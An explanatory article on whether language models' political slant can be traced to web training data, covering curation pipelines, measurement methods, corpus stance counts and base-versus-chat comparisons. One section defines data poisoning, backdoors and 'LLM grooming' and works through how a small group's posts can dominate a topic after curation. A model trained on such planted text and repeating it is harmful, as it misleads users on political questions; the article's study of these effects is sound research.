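# Can a language model's political slant be traced to the web pages and online communities it learned from?

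## How does web text become part of a language model, and what would it mean to trace a slant?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn to predict text from a training corpus, billions of documents that developers gather mostly from the public web. Many people now ask chatbots political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used a chatbot when deciding how to vote.

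A political slant is a consistent tendency to favour one side's positions, parties or governments across many differently worded questions, so a single odd answer does not count. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reviews studies that gave chatbots political questionnaires and reports broad agreement that the replies lean left. A slant can also favour a government. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

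Web text is an obvious possible source of a language model's political slant. Anyone can publish on the web, and a few publishers, forums and campaigns produce far more than everyone else. If a model learned from their writing, its slant might come from them. Whether anyone can trace it back depends on how web pages are processed and used in training.

### From a forum thread to a chatbot

A thread on a town's discussion board about a planned bypass can become training data if a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, reaches it. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The June archive drew on 33.6 million registered domains and included 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive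 Now Available* (2026). Site owners can tell crawlers to stay away, so the archive already over-represents people who don't mind being crawled or don't know they can refuse.

Commercial developers mostly don't disclose the next steps. The best public view comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code of every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 104 Common Crawl archives, which run from 2013 to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Their curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns crawled pages into a corpus, first extracted the main text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed spam addresses, repetitive pages, pages with too many symbols, and very short or very long pages. The length rule alone removed 103 billion documents, about 40% of the total, and would probably remove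 a thread with only two short replies. A language filter kept only English pages. After these steps, 38.7 billion documents remained.

Deduplication then removed repeated text in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the version the crawler collected last. The third removed long repeated passages inside documents. This left 9.7 billion documents, roughly one in 26 of those the crawler had collected.

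Deduplication makes tracing harder because it damages provenance, the record of where a document came from, who wrote it and when. If fifty local sites reprint a government press release, the copy that is kept may carry the address of the last site to reprint it. Other details are never recorded. *CORTEX*, a 2026 paper on organising web corpora, compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and reports that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date. The web address often does survive, and Ceron and colleagues used it to sort news articles by outlet.

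Pages that survive deduplication do not all count equally. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics, including politics, and scored each page for quality with a small classifier. The classifier's examples of good text were chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of explanations from a Reddit forum, while its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. Within a topic, the best pages may appear in the corpus up to seven times and the worst not at all. The researchers set the topic proportions using trial runs on benchmark tasks, which sharply increased the share of science and software. Political balance was not one of the criteria. Other pipelines differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on one of them, calls the core design of Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous", so tracing a slant through them would involve similar difficulties. Companies with their own crawlers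 may do things differently.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes the corpus as a long series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, of which the bypass thread might supply a few thousand. The model doesn't store the page's address and usually doesn't store a copy of its text. Most of the difficulty in tracing a slant arises because the page leaves only a tiny change in a great many parameters, blended with the changes from every other page.

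Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If asked whether the town should build the bypass, it may well continue as the forum would, with another angry opinion or another question. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers the question, usually with some care to mention both sides. Olmo 3 Instruct learned first from example conversations to imitate, then from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Much post-training material is synthetic or written to order, so a slant that arises at this stage may not come from any web page.

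The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not always clear. Between the two, Ettinger and colleagues ran a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion selected tokens, which already included instructions and worked reasoning. Another 5.9% of that mix was question-and-answer text they generated from Reddit posts. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore does not always separate the effects of web text from those of other training data.

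### How a small source can dominate a topic

Contamination is an unwanted shift in a corpus that comes from a source's volume or concentration, whether or not anyone intended it. Poisoning is deliberately placing text so that models trained on it will behave as the author wants. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, distinguish two aims an attacker may have. One is to make a future model repeat particular claims, narratives or recommendations to its users. The other is to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer a certain phrase with nonsense. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

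People can shift a training corpus without thinking about language models at all. A campaign group may flood comment sections to sway voters. The regulars of a busy forum may simply like talking about one subject. A state news agency writes for its own citizens, and hundreds of outlets reprint it. Each of these can shift the corpus as effectively as deliberate sabotage, because intent matters for blame and defence but hardly affects how a model trains on the text.

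How large the shift looks depends on what it is measured against. Suppose a finished corpus holds 10 million documents, of which 2,000 mention the bypass, and a group that opposes the road adds 1,000 posts. Those posts make up about 0.01% of the whole corpus, so a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain one of them on average. But they make up a third of the 3,000 documents that now mention the bypass. The first figure is the poison rate, if the group planted the posts to influence the model, and the second is the group's topic share. In general, a source that supplies *a* documents on a topic, where everybody else supplies *n*, has a topic share of *a*/(*a* + *n*), which does not depend on the size of the corpus. Ten times as many pages on unrelated subjects would cut the poison rate to about 0.001% and leave the topic share at a third.

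A group's share of the documents on a topic matters because a model learns what tends to follow the words "the bypass" largely from passages that contain those words or similar ones. The model also learns from writing about roads and councils in general, which dilutes the group's influence, so a third of the documents need not have a third of the effect. Curation can also change the share greatly. If the group's thousand posts were one text pasted a thousand times, deduplication would leave a single copy against 2,000 other documents. In the extreme case, which the procedure allows, the posts would be varied and well written, and the quality step would include each of them seven times and every other document once. The group would then account for 7,000 of 9,000 documents, or 78%.

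In real corpora too, a source can supply a small share of all the text but a much larger share of the text on one topic. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for documents that share distinctive wording with media the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. The effect should be strongest on topics with little reliable text, known as data voids.

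### Three ways to measure a slant

The most common way to measure a model's political slant is to ask whether it agrees with policy statements. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Swapping "agree or disagree" for "disagree or agree" can reverse a chatbot's reply, so the researchers wrote each statement in six formulations, including a negated one, and combined each with 12 instructions. They sampled every resulting prompt 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers into a score between −1 and 1 for each of eight policy areas. A score near either end means the model takes the same side under almost any wording, and a score near zero means its answers switch between sides. The method works poorly on base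 models, which often fail to answer the question.

A chatbot may also refuse to take sides and still treat the sides differently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with paired prompts about subjects that have similar roles in opposing camps, such as Obama and Reagan. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a ten-point indictment when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own, so one language model scores the two together for uneven framing, while another scores each reply for helpfulness. Both scores are necessary because a model can be even-handed but useless if it hedges everything, or helpful but slanted in both directions if it argues whatever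 the prompt invites. A judge with the same slant as the model might not notice it. Phan and colleagues found that the ranking of models held up under different judges, which is some reassurance, though all the judges may miss the same slant.

The third approach skips the model's replies and reads its probabilities. Lerner and Yvon fed party manifestos and parliamentary speeches to ten models and computed the perplexity of each text:

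perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(text))

Here L is the number of tokens and P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If one party's texts consistently get a higher perplexity than another's, the model predicts that party's language less well. In a more targeted test, Graf and colleagues took sentences that favour one company over a rival, swapped the names, and counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the version the attacker wanted.

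Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described disputes between two countries to a language model, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They also reversed the order of the countries and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, so that any bias toward the letter A would cancel out. They measured the preference in log-odds, where +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour.

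Methods of this kind suit base models because they don't require the model to answer like a polite assistant. But a model may assign a high probability to a text without endorsing it. For example, it might predict social-democratic prose well because much official writing sounds similar. Forced choices also mean little when the model assigns almost no probability to either answer letter, as happened with one of Bladon and Bent's base models.

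Results from all three methods can be placed on a single left–right scale, but that scale loses a lot of information. Lerner and Yvon ranked party families across ten languages, using a measure on which a perfectly fair model would score 2.0 for each family. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.3 for social democrats, 1.8 for liberals, 2.4 for conservatives and 0.4 for nationalists, so its scores did not change steadily from left to right. The scale also cannot represent a preference for China over Japan. And a model can score exactly in the centre on policy questions while writing more warmly about one side's heroes.

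### What a model learned and what it looked up

Many chatbots can search the web while they answer. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, trained Olmo 3 Instruct to call outside functions when a user needs information. Text retrieved this way is available to the model only during that conversation and does not change its parameters. When a chatbot repeats a propaganda site's claim, it may have learned the claim in pretraining or retrieved it while answering.

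Slant from search results and slant from pretraining call for different remedies and different tests. A search provider can drop a bad site quickly, whereas a developer who wants to undo pretraining may have to train the model again. To tell the two apart, researchers can switch search off and repeat the question, or they can check dates. Olmo 3's web archives end in December 2024, so a page that first appeared in 2025 cannot have shaped its pretraining. LLM grooming, the practice of publishing propaganda in bulk so that chatbots will repeat it, can work by either route, and an audit of a chatbot with search turned on cannot show which route was responsible.

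### Four meanings of "traced"

Claims to have traced a model's slant to its sources vary greatly in strength. The weakest is *presence*, meaning that the source's text is in the training data. Researchers can check this in an open corpus with one of several search tools. Closed corpora allow only indirect evidence, such as Waight and colleagues' test of whether commercial models could complete distinctive state-media phrases from their first half. Presence shows only that a source could have influenced the model. A page may be collected but then removed by quality filtering, and a page that stays in may have no measurable effect.

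*Match* means that the model's views resemble those of the source, or of the corpus as a whole. Ceron and colleagues, for example, correlate the stances of documents with the stances of models, and they describe the link as "associative rather than causal". Many things besides the source's influence could produce the resemblance. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a comparison of models from different regions, points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once. Chinese regulations also require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes, so a model might match state media because its developer complied with those regulations.

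A source *causes* a slant if the model would lean less without it. The clean way to test this is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the source. Graf and colleagues did this on a small scale, pretraining models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without traces of planted text. Waight and colleagues gave an existing open model additional pretraining on state media and compared its answers with the original's. Such experiments show that a source can shift a model of that size trained in that way. Applying the result to a commercial chatbot, which has a secret corpus and heavy post-training, needs further evidence. Waight and colleagues say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the claim alone.

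The most demanding claim is *attribution*, which holds that particular documents made a particular answer more likely. In principle, the influence of document *d* on an answer is the difference between the answer's log-probability under a model trained on the full corpus and under one trained without *d*. Nobody can retrain a model for each of billions of documents, so data attribution methods estimate this difference. Even a perfect estimate could mislead when a source repeats the same point many times. If one of the thousand bypass posts were deleted, the other 999 would still make its point, so each post on its own may score close to zero even though deleting all of them would remove the shift.

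## What political writing do open training corpora contain, and do models match it?

To test whether a model's views match its training corpus, researchers need access to that corpus. Ceron and colleagues chose three model families, Olmo, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data is open and overlaps little. Falcon 2 learned mainly from RefinedWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and Pythia learned from the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, scientific papers and other collections. In September 2026 the researchers published a new version of their study that replaced Olmo 2 with Olmo 3 and used a different classifier for political leaning. Several of the main figures changed as a result.

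### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Labelling 100,000 documents took the researchers about a day on one powerful graphics processor. At that speed, labelling Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web pages would take more than 260 years, so they used samples. Their program read through each corpus once and picked a fixed number of documents, giving each the same chance of being chosen. Most samples held about 200,000 documents. As a check, they sampled Dolma, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 2, twice. In the sample of 100,000, 4.1% of documents were left-leaning and 1.5% were right-leaning. In the sample of 200,000, the shares were 4.3% and 1.6%.

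Samples of this size show the broad make-up of a corpus but can't reveal a small organised source. A forum that contributed 10,000 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion pages would have about a one in five chance of appearing in such a sample.

Language models then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions defined the sides in American terms, with Democratic and progressive views on the left and Republican and conservative views on the right. The models were also told to consider vocabulary, policy positions and what a document leaves out. The vocabulary list may tilt the count a little, because it gives "estate tax" as left-leaning and "death tax" as right-leaning, although estate tax is the legal name and a neutral page about inheritance would use it. The neutral label covers both balanced political writing and everything that isn't political, such as recipes and computer code.

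The table gives the results. Apart from the first row, the figures come from the earlier version of the study.

| Corpus | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolma | Olmo 2 pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Olmo 2 midtraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
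| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 2 post-training | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 2 post-training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The ratio ranged from 2.3 to about 12 in the earlier version and ranges from 1.66 to 6.28 in the latest. For Olmo, both the corpora and the classifier changed between versions. For RefinedWeb and the Pile, the left and right counts are identical in both versions. Two different classifiers would hardly agree that closely on 400,000 documents, so the researchers probably did not relabel these two corpora. If so, the gap between Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb may come as much from the change of classifier as from the text.

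Classifier errors could produce a left lean like the one measured in the web corpora. Ceron and colleagues tested both classifiers on news articles from 94 of the most visited American outlets, which trained annotators had rated from very left to very right. The earlier classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, wrongly labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. It produced about the same ratios for the web corpora. More than nine in ten documents in Dolma are neutral, so even a modest error rate could create many false left and right labels. If the classifier misread ordinary web pages 30% as often as it misread news, about 4% of Dolma would look left-leaning and 1.6% right-leaning even if the corpus held no political writing. The measured figures were 4.2% and 1.5%.

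The true error rate on web pages is probably much lower, because most of them are easy to classify. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, and the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. Only 658 documents were in a group about government and elections. Still, the direction of the ratios is more reliable than their exact values.

The new classifier combines two models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. If one labels a document left or right and the other labels it neutral, the classifier uses the political label. If one labels it left and the other right, it uses Gemma's label. Their errors run the other way, since each model alone found only half of the left-leaning test articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones. By its published error rates, Qwen alone would have counted about 1.2 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, while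 the annotators counted 1.8. Combining the models should recover some of the missed articles, but the fall in the left-to-right ratio from 2.8 in Dolma to 1.8 in Dolma 3 may partly be due to how it was measured.

Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that needs no classifier for the web pages, counting documents from the 94 news outlets, of which annotators rated 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and 1.34% of RefinedWeb, compared with 0.20% and 0.22% for right-leaning outlets. About 85% of the documents from these outlets therefore come from left-leaning ones. But left-leaning outlets make up 79% of the list, so the average left-leaning outlet contributes only somewhat more than the average right-leaning one. In the earlier version, correcting for this lowered the left-leaning share to between 59% and 65%.

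The uncorrected 85% describes the text from popular American news sites that a model trains on. The corrected figure is better for judging whether crawling and curation favour one side, and by that measure the tilt is mild. Most of the imbalance comes from which outlets attract large audiences and how the annotators rated them.

### Where the political documents come from

The earlier version of the study also listed the websites that the political documents in Olmo 2's corpora came from. The September 2026 version replaces this list with the outlet check, so the details below describe Dolma and Dolmino, not Olmo 3's corpora.

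Blogs were the largest source of political writing, with BlogSpot and WordPress ahead of every other site. Among the 25 largest sources, blogs accounted for 17% of the right-leaning documents in Dolma and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while high-ranking news outlets accounted for 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost contributed the most left-leaning documents, well ahead of papers such as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

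Right-leaning sources included established titles such as *National Review* and *The Telegraph*, but the discussion forum FreeRepublic and the opinion site Townhall were more prominent. In Dolmino, which the Olmo developers filtered more strictly, news outlets supplied 14% of left-leaning documents and only 1% of right-leaning ones. Apart from blogs, its right-leaning text came largely from the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, a conservative Christian encyclopedia, with Townhall less prominent. Its left-leaning sources included Wikipedia.

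A model trained on this mixture would therefore be exposed to left-wing views more often in professional journalism and to right-wing views more often in blogs, forums and religious sites. FreeRepublic also shows that an online community can be a visible part of the right-leaning text. Its place on the list shows only that it is present, though, and its rank among right-leaning documents is little indication of its weight in the whole corpus, because those documents make up 1.5% of the total.

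Left- and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same subjects. In Dolma 3, 16 of the 20 most common topics on the left were also among the 20 most common on the right. The four that were only in the left's top 20 concerned gay and transgender people, gender equality, race and social media, and housing and energy. The four only in the right's concerned Christianity, free markets, taxes in Congress, and the regulation of internet providers. The two sides differed in emphasis within shared subjects. In the earlier version, right-leaning documents on climate stressed economic stability and distrust of rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority.

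### Do the models take the same sides as their corpora?

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues. The model's score comes from its answers to the 239 voting-advice statements, with consistent answers counting for more. If *r* is the model's average answer to a statement, from −1 for always disagreeing to 1 for always agreeing, and *a* is 1 or −1 depending on whether agreement favours the policy, the score on an issue is

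score = Σ |*r*| · (*a* · *r*) / Σ |*r*|

If a model answers 0.9 to one of two statements that favour an issue and −0.1 to the other, a plain average would be 0.4, but this formula gives 0.8 because the answer near zero counts for little. The weighting reduces noise, but it also makes a model look more decided than its answers are.

For the corpora, another classifier judged whether each document supports or opposes each policy. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus scores (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*). Dolma, for example, contained 4,219 documents in favour of a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities, and 1,137 against, which gives 0.58. The researchers tested the classifier on 200 hand-labelled documents, and on average 77% of its labels were right. However, on three of the eight issues, fewer than 30 of those documents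 took a side. The scores below are calculated from the published document counts.

| Policy issue | Dolma (Olmo 2) | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
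| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

The models' scores correlate with the corpora's scores at an average of 0.88 across pairs of models and corpora, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Pythia has the lowest correlation, at 0.66. Ceron and colleagues describe this as strong evidence that the make-up of the training data is a key factor in what models say, but acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation.

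The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because each correlation is based on only eight points. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and Pythia's does not. By the standard formula, a measured correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Support for four of the eight policies is a left-wing position and support for the other four is a right-wing one, so any corpus or model that leans left overall will score above zero on the first four rows of the table and below zero on the last four. A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side on every issue with equal strength would have scores that correlate with Dolma's at 0.93, higher than the average for the real models. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that corpora and models both lean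 left, but it is only weak evidence that a model has picked up the particular pattern of its corpus.

Comparing a model with other corpora also can't show which corpus its views came from, let alone which source. The three columns of the table are nearly the same, and the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.997. A model that learned from the Pile would match RefinedWeb about as well as it matched the Pile. This similarity may help to explain why models from different developers have similar slants, as Ceron and colleagues suggest.

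The two sets of scores also measure somewhat different things. The voting-advice statements are European, while the documents are mostly in English and often about the United States. The mismatch was clearest for foreign policy, where the statements mostly concern the European Union and the documents discuss the Middle East, the war in Ukraine, the Guantánamo prison and trade with China. In the earlier version, the pretraining corpora opposed an open foreign policy, one of the eight points, while the models favoured it. With the different stance classifier used in the latest version, the counts put the same corpora mildly in favour.

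Finally, language models labelled the documents. A classifier with its own slant may label ambiguous pages the way a similar model would answer a question, which would raise the correlation even if the corpus had no influence. Ceron and colleagues' hand-labelled documents limit this problem but do not remove it.

### A narrower test with Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a similar comparison with 32 points instead of eight, using a survey that asked Americans whether they agreed with 32 US Supreme Court decisions. In one of these decisions, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Overall, 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

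The researchers asked eight models the same questions, with six wordings and five answers to each, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. They also searched five open corpora, including Dolma and the Pile, for keywords about each case. A search for terms such as "lethal injection" and "capital punishment" found 206 documents in Dolma for a case about execution methods. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and they used the average as the corpus's position on that case. On 80 documents that people had also rated, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings.

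Only two of the eight models, both versions of the first Olmo, were trained on exactly the corpus under comparison, Dolma. Their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. The higher correlation means that the documents account for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers from case to case. Both models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched any group of survey respondents. If they simply favored Democratic positions, they should have matched Democratic respondents at least as well as they matched Dolma.

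However, every model except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whether or not it had learned from them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose corpus is secret, also matched the open corpora better than it matched people. BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained in many languages. Llama 3 70B's result needs particular caution because the model also rated the documents.

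Xu and colleagues also warn against reading too much into which correlation is highest. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest public substitute for its corpus, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not significant in a test for correlations that share a variable. They also found no significant correlation between the models and their post-training data. In the earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' study, by contrast, the Olmo 2 model correlated at 0.93 with the preference pairs it had just been trained on. That study compared eight broad issues, where any general lean to the left seems to raise the correlation, while Xu and colleagues compared 32 separate cases, where a high correlation requires more detailed agreement.

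### Why one report finds a lean to the right

*AI Large Language Model Training*, a report published in February 2026 by two American groups, Innovating for the Public Good and PSG Consulting, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The groups found that the web text available for training is skewed toward "lower-quality and more politically conservative material", according to Innovating for the Public Good's release, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026). Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, did the analysis.

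The researchers checked which of 27 AI crawlers were allowed by each of 153 American news and political websites, but did not examine any training corpus. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of each site's political leaning and factual reliability. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible, and centre-left sites less than 40%. Sites rated "very low" for factual reliability were about 90% accessible, compared with less than 50% for highly reliable sites. Of the seven most important crawlers, the median centre-left outlet blocked all and the median conservative outlet blocked none.

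The blocking gap is well supported. In a separate study of about 4,000 sites, reported by Fast Company Middle East, around 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with only 9.1% of misinformation sites. Among the biggest publishers, blocking follows political lines less clearly. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of worlds biggest news websites now block AI training* lists seven of the top 50 sites as allowing all 11 crawlers in one analysis, including Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, but also The Independent and Politico.

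An access rate counts every website equally, however much it publishes, so it doesn't measure how much content crawlers can collect. Suppose three of four centre-left outlets block crawlers, and one of four far-right outlets does. Access is 25% on the centre-left and 75% on the far right. If each centre-left outlet has published 200,000 pages and each far-right outlet 10,000, crawlers can still collect 200,000 centre-left pages and only 30,000 far-right ones. Ceron and colleagues count documents, which is closer to what a model learns from. In Dolma 3, the left-leaning outlets on their list supplied more than five times as many documents as the right-leaning ones.

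Blocking also affects only future collection. Common Crawl may already have more than a decade of articles from a site that blocks crawlers today, and Olmo 3's web archives go back to 2013. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes research that found millions of articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Atlantic* and other titles in the archive. The crawler could save whole articles from some subscription sites because it never ran the code that checks whether a reader has paid. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that American publishers have asked Common Crawl to stop crawling their sites and delete what it has collected.

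Developers also choose among the pages they can get. Two executives of the media company Ziff Davis analysed several open corpora and concluded that AI developers often favour text from prominent publishers when they select training data, according to a summary by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body. The executives have an interest in that conclusion, since their company wants payment for its articles. Developers also get text through licensing deals, which counts of blocked crawlers miss. Innovating for the Public Good counted about a dozen such deals, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum.

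Some commentators have treated the access figures as a measurement of training data. In Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, Jessica González, a leader of the media campaign group Free Press, wrote that models are "disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources". The figures do not establish that, because they do not count training documents. Complaints of left-wing bias can involve a similar confusion. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias* covers criticism by the conservative Media Research Center, and its main example is how three chatbots summarised recent news about a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Answers about events that recent depend on retrieval, so they reveal little about the politics of a training corpus.

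If centre-left and reliable outlets keep blocking crawlers while others stay open, the news in newer archives should shift toward conservative and less reliable sites, even if older articles keep the total leaning left. Dolma 3 shows little sign of this so far. Left-leaning outlets supply 84.6% of its documents from the listed news sites, compared with 85.9% in RefinedWeb. But Dolma 3 pools archives from 2013 to 2024, so a recent shift would barely affect these figures. Counting the same outlets separately in each year's archive would show whether the balance is shifting and how fast. It would not settle the report's claim about accuracy, because Ceron and colleagues labelled documents by political side and did not rate whether they were true.

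## Is the slant learned from web text or added afterwards?

Even if a chatbot and the web text it learned from both lean left, the chatbot's slant may have been added afterwards, in post-training. In that case, its source would be the example conversations and preference judgements used in post-training, not the web pages. Several groups have compared base models with the chat models built from them, but they disagree about which stage matters, mostly because they measured different things.

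### Evidence that post-training adds the slant

Bladon and Bent tested seven open models from seven companies, three Western and four Chinese. Each model came in a base and a chat version with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 79 short accounts of a dispute between two unnamed countries. In one, the second country shoots down an aircraft from the first that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second calls the incursion deliberate. Bladon and Bent inserted the names of 28 pairs of countries and asked the models, in English, French and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably.

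This forced-choice probe measures the model's preference between the answers "A" and "B" before it writes anything. The scores are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The main results use only the 31 accounts for which the model usually changed its preferred country when the question changed from "more justifiably" to "less justifiably". A model that picks the same country for both questions is probably responding to the wording or the order.

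The clearest result came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold change in odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds. The change from the base model is about 21-fold.

The other Chinese-made models moved less than Qwen. Baichuan went from −0.25 to +0.17 and GLM from −1.47 to −0.10, while Yi moved slightly against China, from −0.47 to −0.72. All three Western models also moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Post-training therefore moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country in six of the seven families. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is suggestive at best, and much weaker evidence than the Qwen result.

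Mistral, the one French-made model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when the question was in English and +0.45 when it was in French. The English score is shaky, because the chat model put only 9% of its probability on the two answer letters. Bladon and Bent describe Mistral as the only chat model that favours France in French, but in their table of French-language results, five of the other six models also score above zero. The shift may therefore be due as much to the language of the question as to Mistral being made in France.

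In one check, the researchers replaced real countries with invented ones. Qwen's chat model gave its highest score, +0.88, to Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and its lowest, −1.03, to Bretherland, which sounds English. No web page describes a dispute involving Zhaodong, so the preference must come from broad associations with names. Even a perfect data attribution method might trace those associations to a huge number of documents.

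The probe may also overstate the slant a user would see. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China and China's opponents almost equally often.

A larger comparison of chat models fits the idea that makers shape their models. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), researchers asked 19 chat models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then to rate how favourable their own descriptions were. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

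The study included no base models, so its results cannot separate the effect of a company's post-training from that of its choice of web text. A model's judgment of the same person also varied with the language of the question. A company's general policy cannot easily explain this, but differences between the Chinese-language and English-language web could, and so could post-training data that differ by language.

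Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied the reward models used in post-training. These score possible replies, and developers then train the chat model to produce replies that score highly. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preference judgements, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Training a chat model on such scores would push it slightly to the left each time a political subject came up.

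### Evidence that pretraining supplies it

A second experiment by Fulay and colleagues points to the opposite conclusion. They built new reward models from three sizes of the Pythia base model, using four datasets of true and false statements on topics like science and everyday facts. At most about 2% of any dataset touched on politics, and they removed the political items they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

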